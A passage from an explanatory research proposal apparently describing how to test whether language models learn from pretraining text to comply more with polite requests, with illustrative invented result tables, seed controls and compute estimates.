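| Politeness succeeds more often | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| No difference | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Politeness succeeds less often | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Using equal numbers of polite and blunt requests keeps the overall success rate the same in each corpus, so no model would learn that people are more generous in general. The size of the favour, the relationship between the speakers, the length of the request and the tone of the replies would also have to match. If the tone differed, the model might learn only that polite people get polite answers. The rest of the pretraining text would be identical, and the exchanges could make up about 1% of the total, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

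The researchers would train small models from scratch on each corpus and test them on favours that didn't appear in the exchanges. They would give each base model a polite and a blunt version of each request and compare the probabilities of a reply that grants it. After identical post-training, they would repeat the test with borderline requests and check whether the replies contained what the user asked for.

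For each model, the main measure would be:

courtesy gap = compliance with polite requests − compliance with blunt requests

These invented gaps, in percentage points, show how the results could distinguish between the explanations. "More" and "less" refer to the corpora in which politeness succeeds more or less often.

| What happens | More, before post-training | Less, before | More, after post-training | Less, after |
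|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying survives | +10 | −10 | +5 | −5 |
| Post-training removes it | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training replaces it | +10 | −10 | +5 | +5 |
| Models never learn it, but post-training creates a gap | 0 | 0 | +5 | +5 |

Subtracting the "less" gap from the "more" gap isolates the effect of the altered text. After post-training, that effect is 10 points in the first row and zero in the others. The corpus with no difference would show how much courtesy matters because of the rest of the training text.

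If the gap disappeared after post-training, the researchers should test again after some harmless further training, because the difference between Maini and colleagues' models returned after such training. They should also train several models on each corpus with different random seeds. Itzhak and colleagues found that the size of a bias could vary considerably between seeds even with identical fine-tuning data.

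Extra versions of post-training could test the other explanations with less computing power than repeating pretraining. One version could include refusals of blunt requests only, and another could include refusals of both blunt and polite requests. If politeness increased compliance only in the first version, the likely cause would be refusal training that left out polite requests. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers would test whether agreeableness explains the effect. To test whether the model is inferring the user's purpose, the researchers could add a stated purpose to some prompts without making them more polite.

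The main experiment is affordable for a well-funded group. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. Training three models on each of three corpora would take about 180,000 hours at that size, or roughly 45,000 with 1.7-billion-parameter models and the same amount of text. Changing only the last tenth of pretraining would take much less compute, and Tice and colleagues found that this gave most of the benefit of their documents.

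A positive result would show that models can learn from human exchanges to favour polite requests, and that this tendency can survive post-training. It wouldn't show that existing models learned it that way. The 20-point difference in the invented corpora is much clearer than any in the recordings or on Wikipedia, so the researchers would also need to test smaller differences, including ones close to those in real text.
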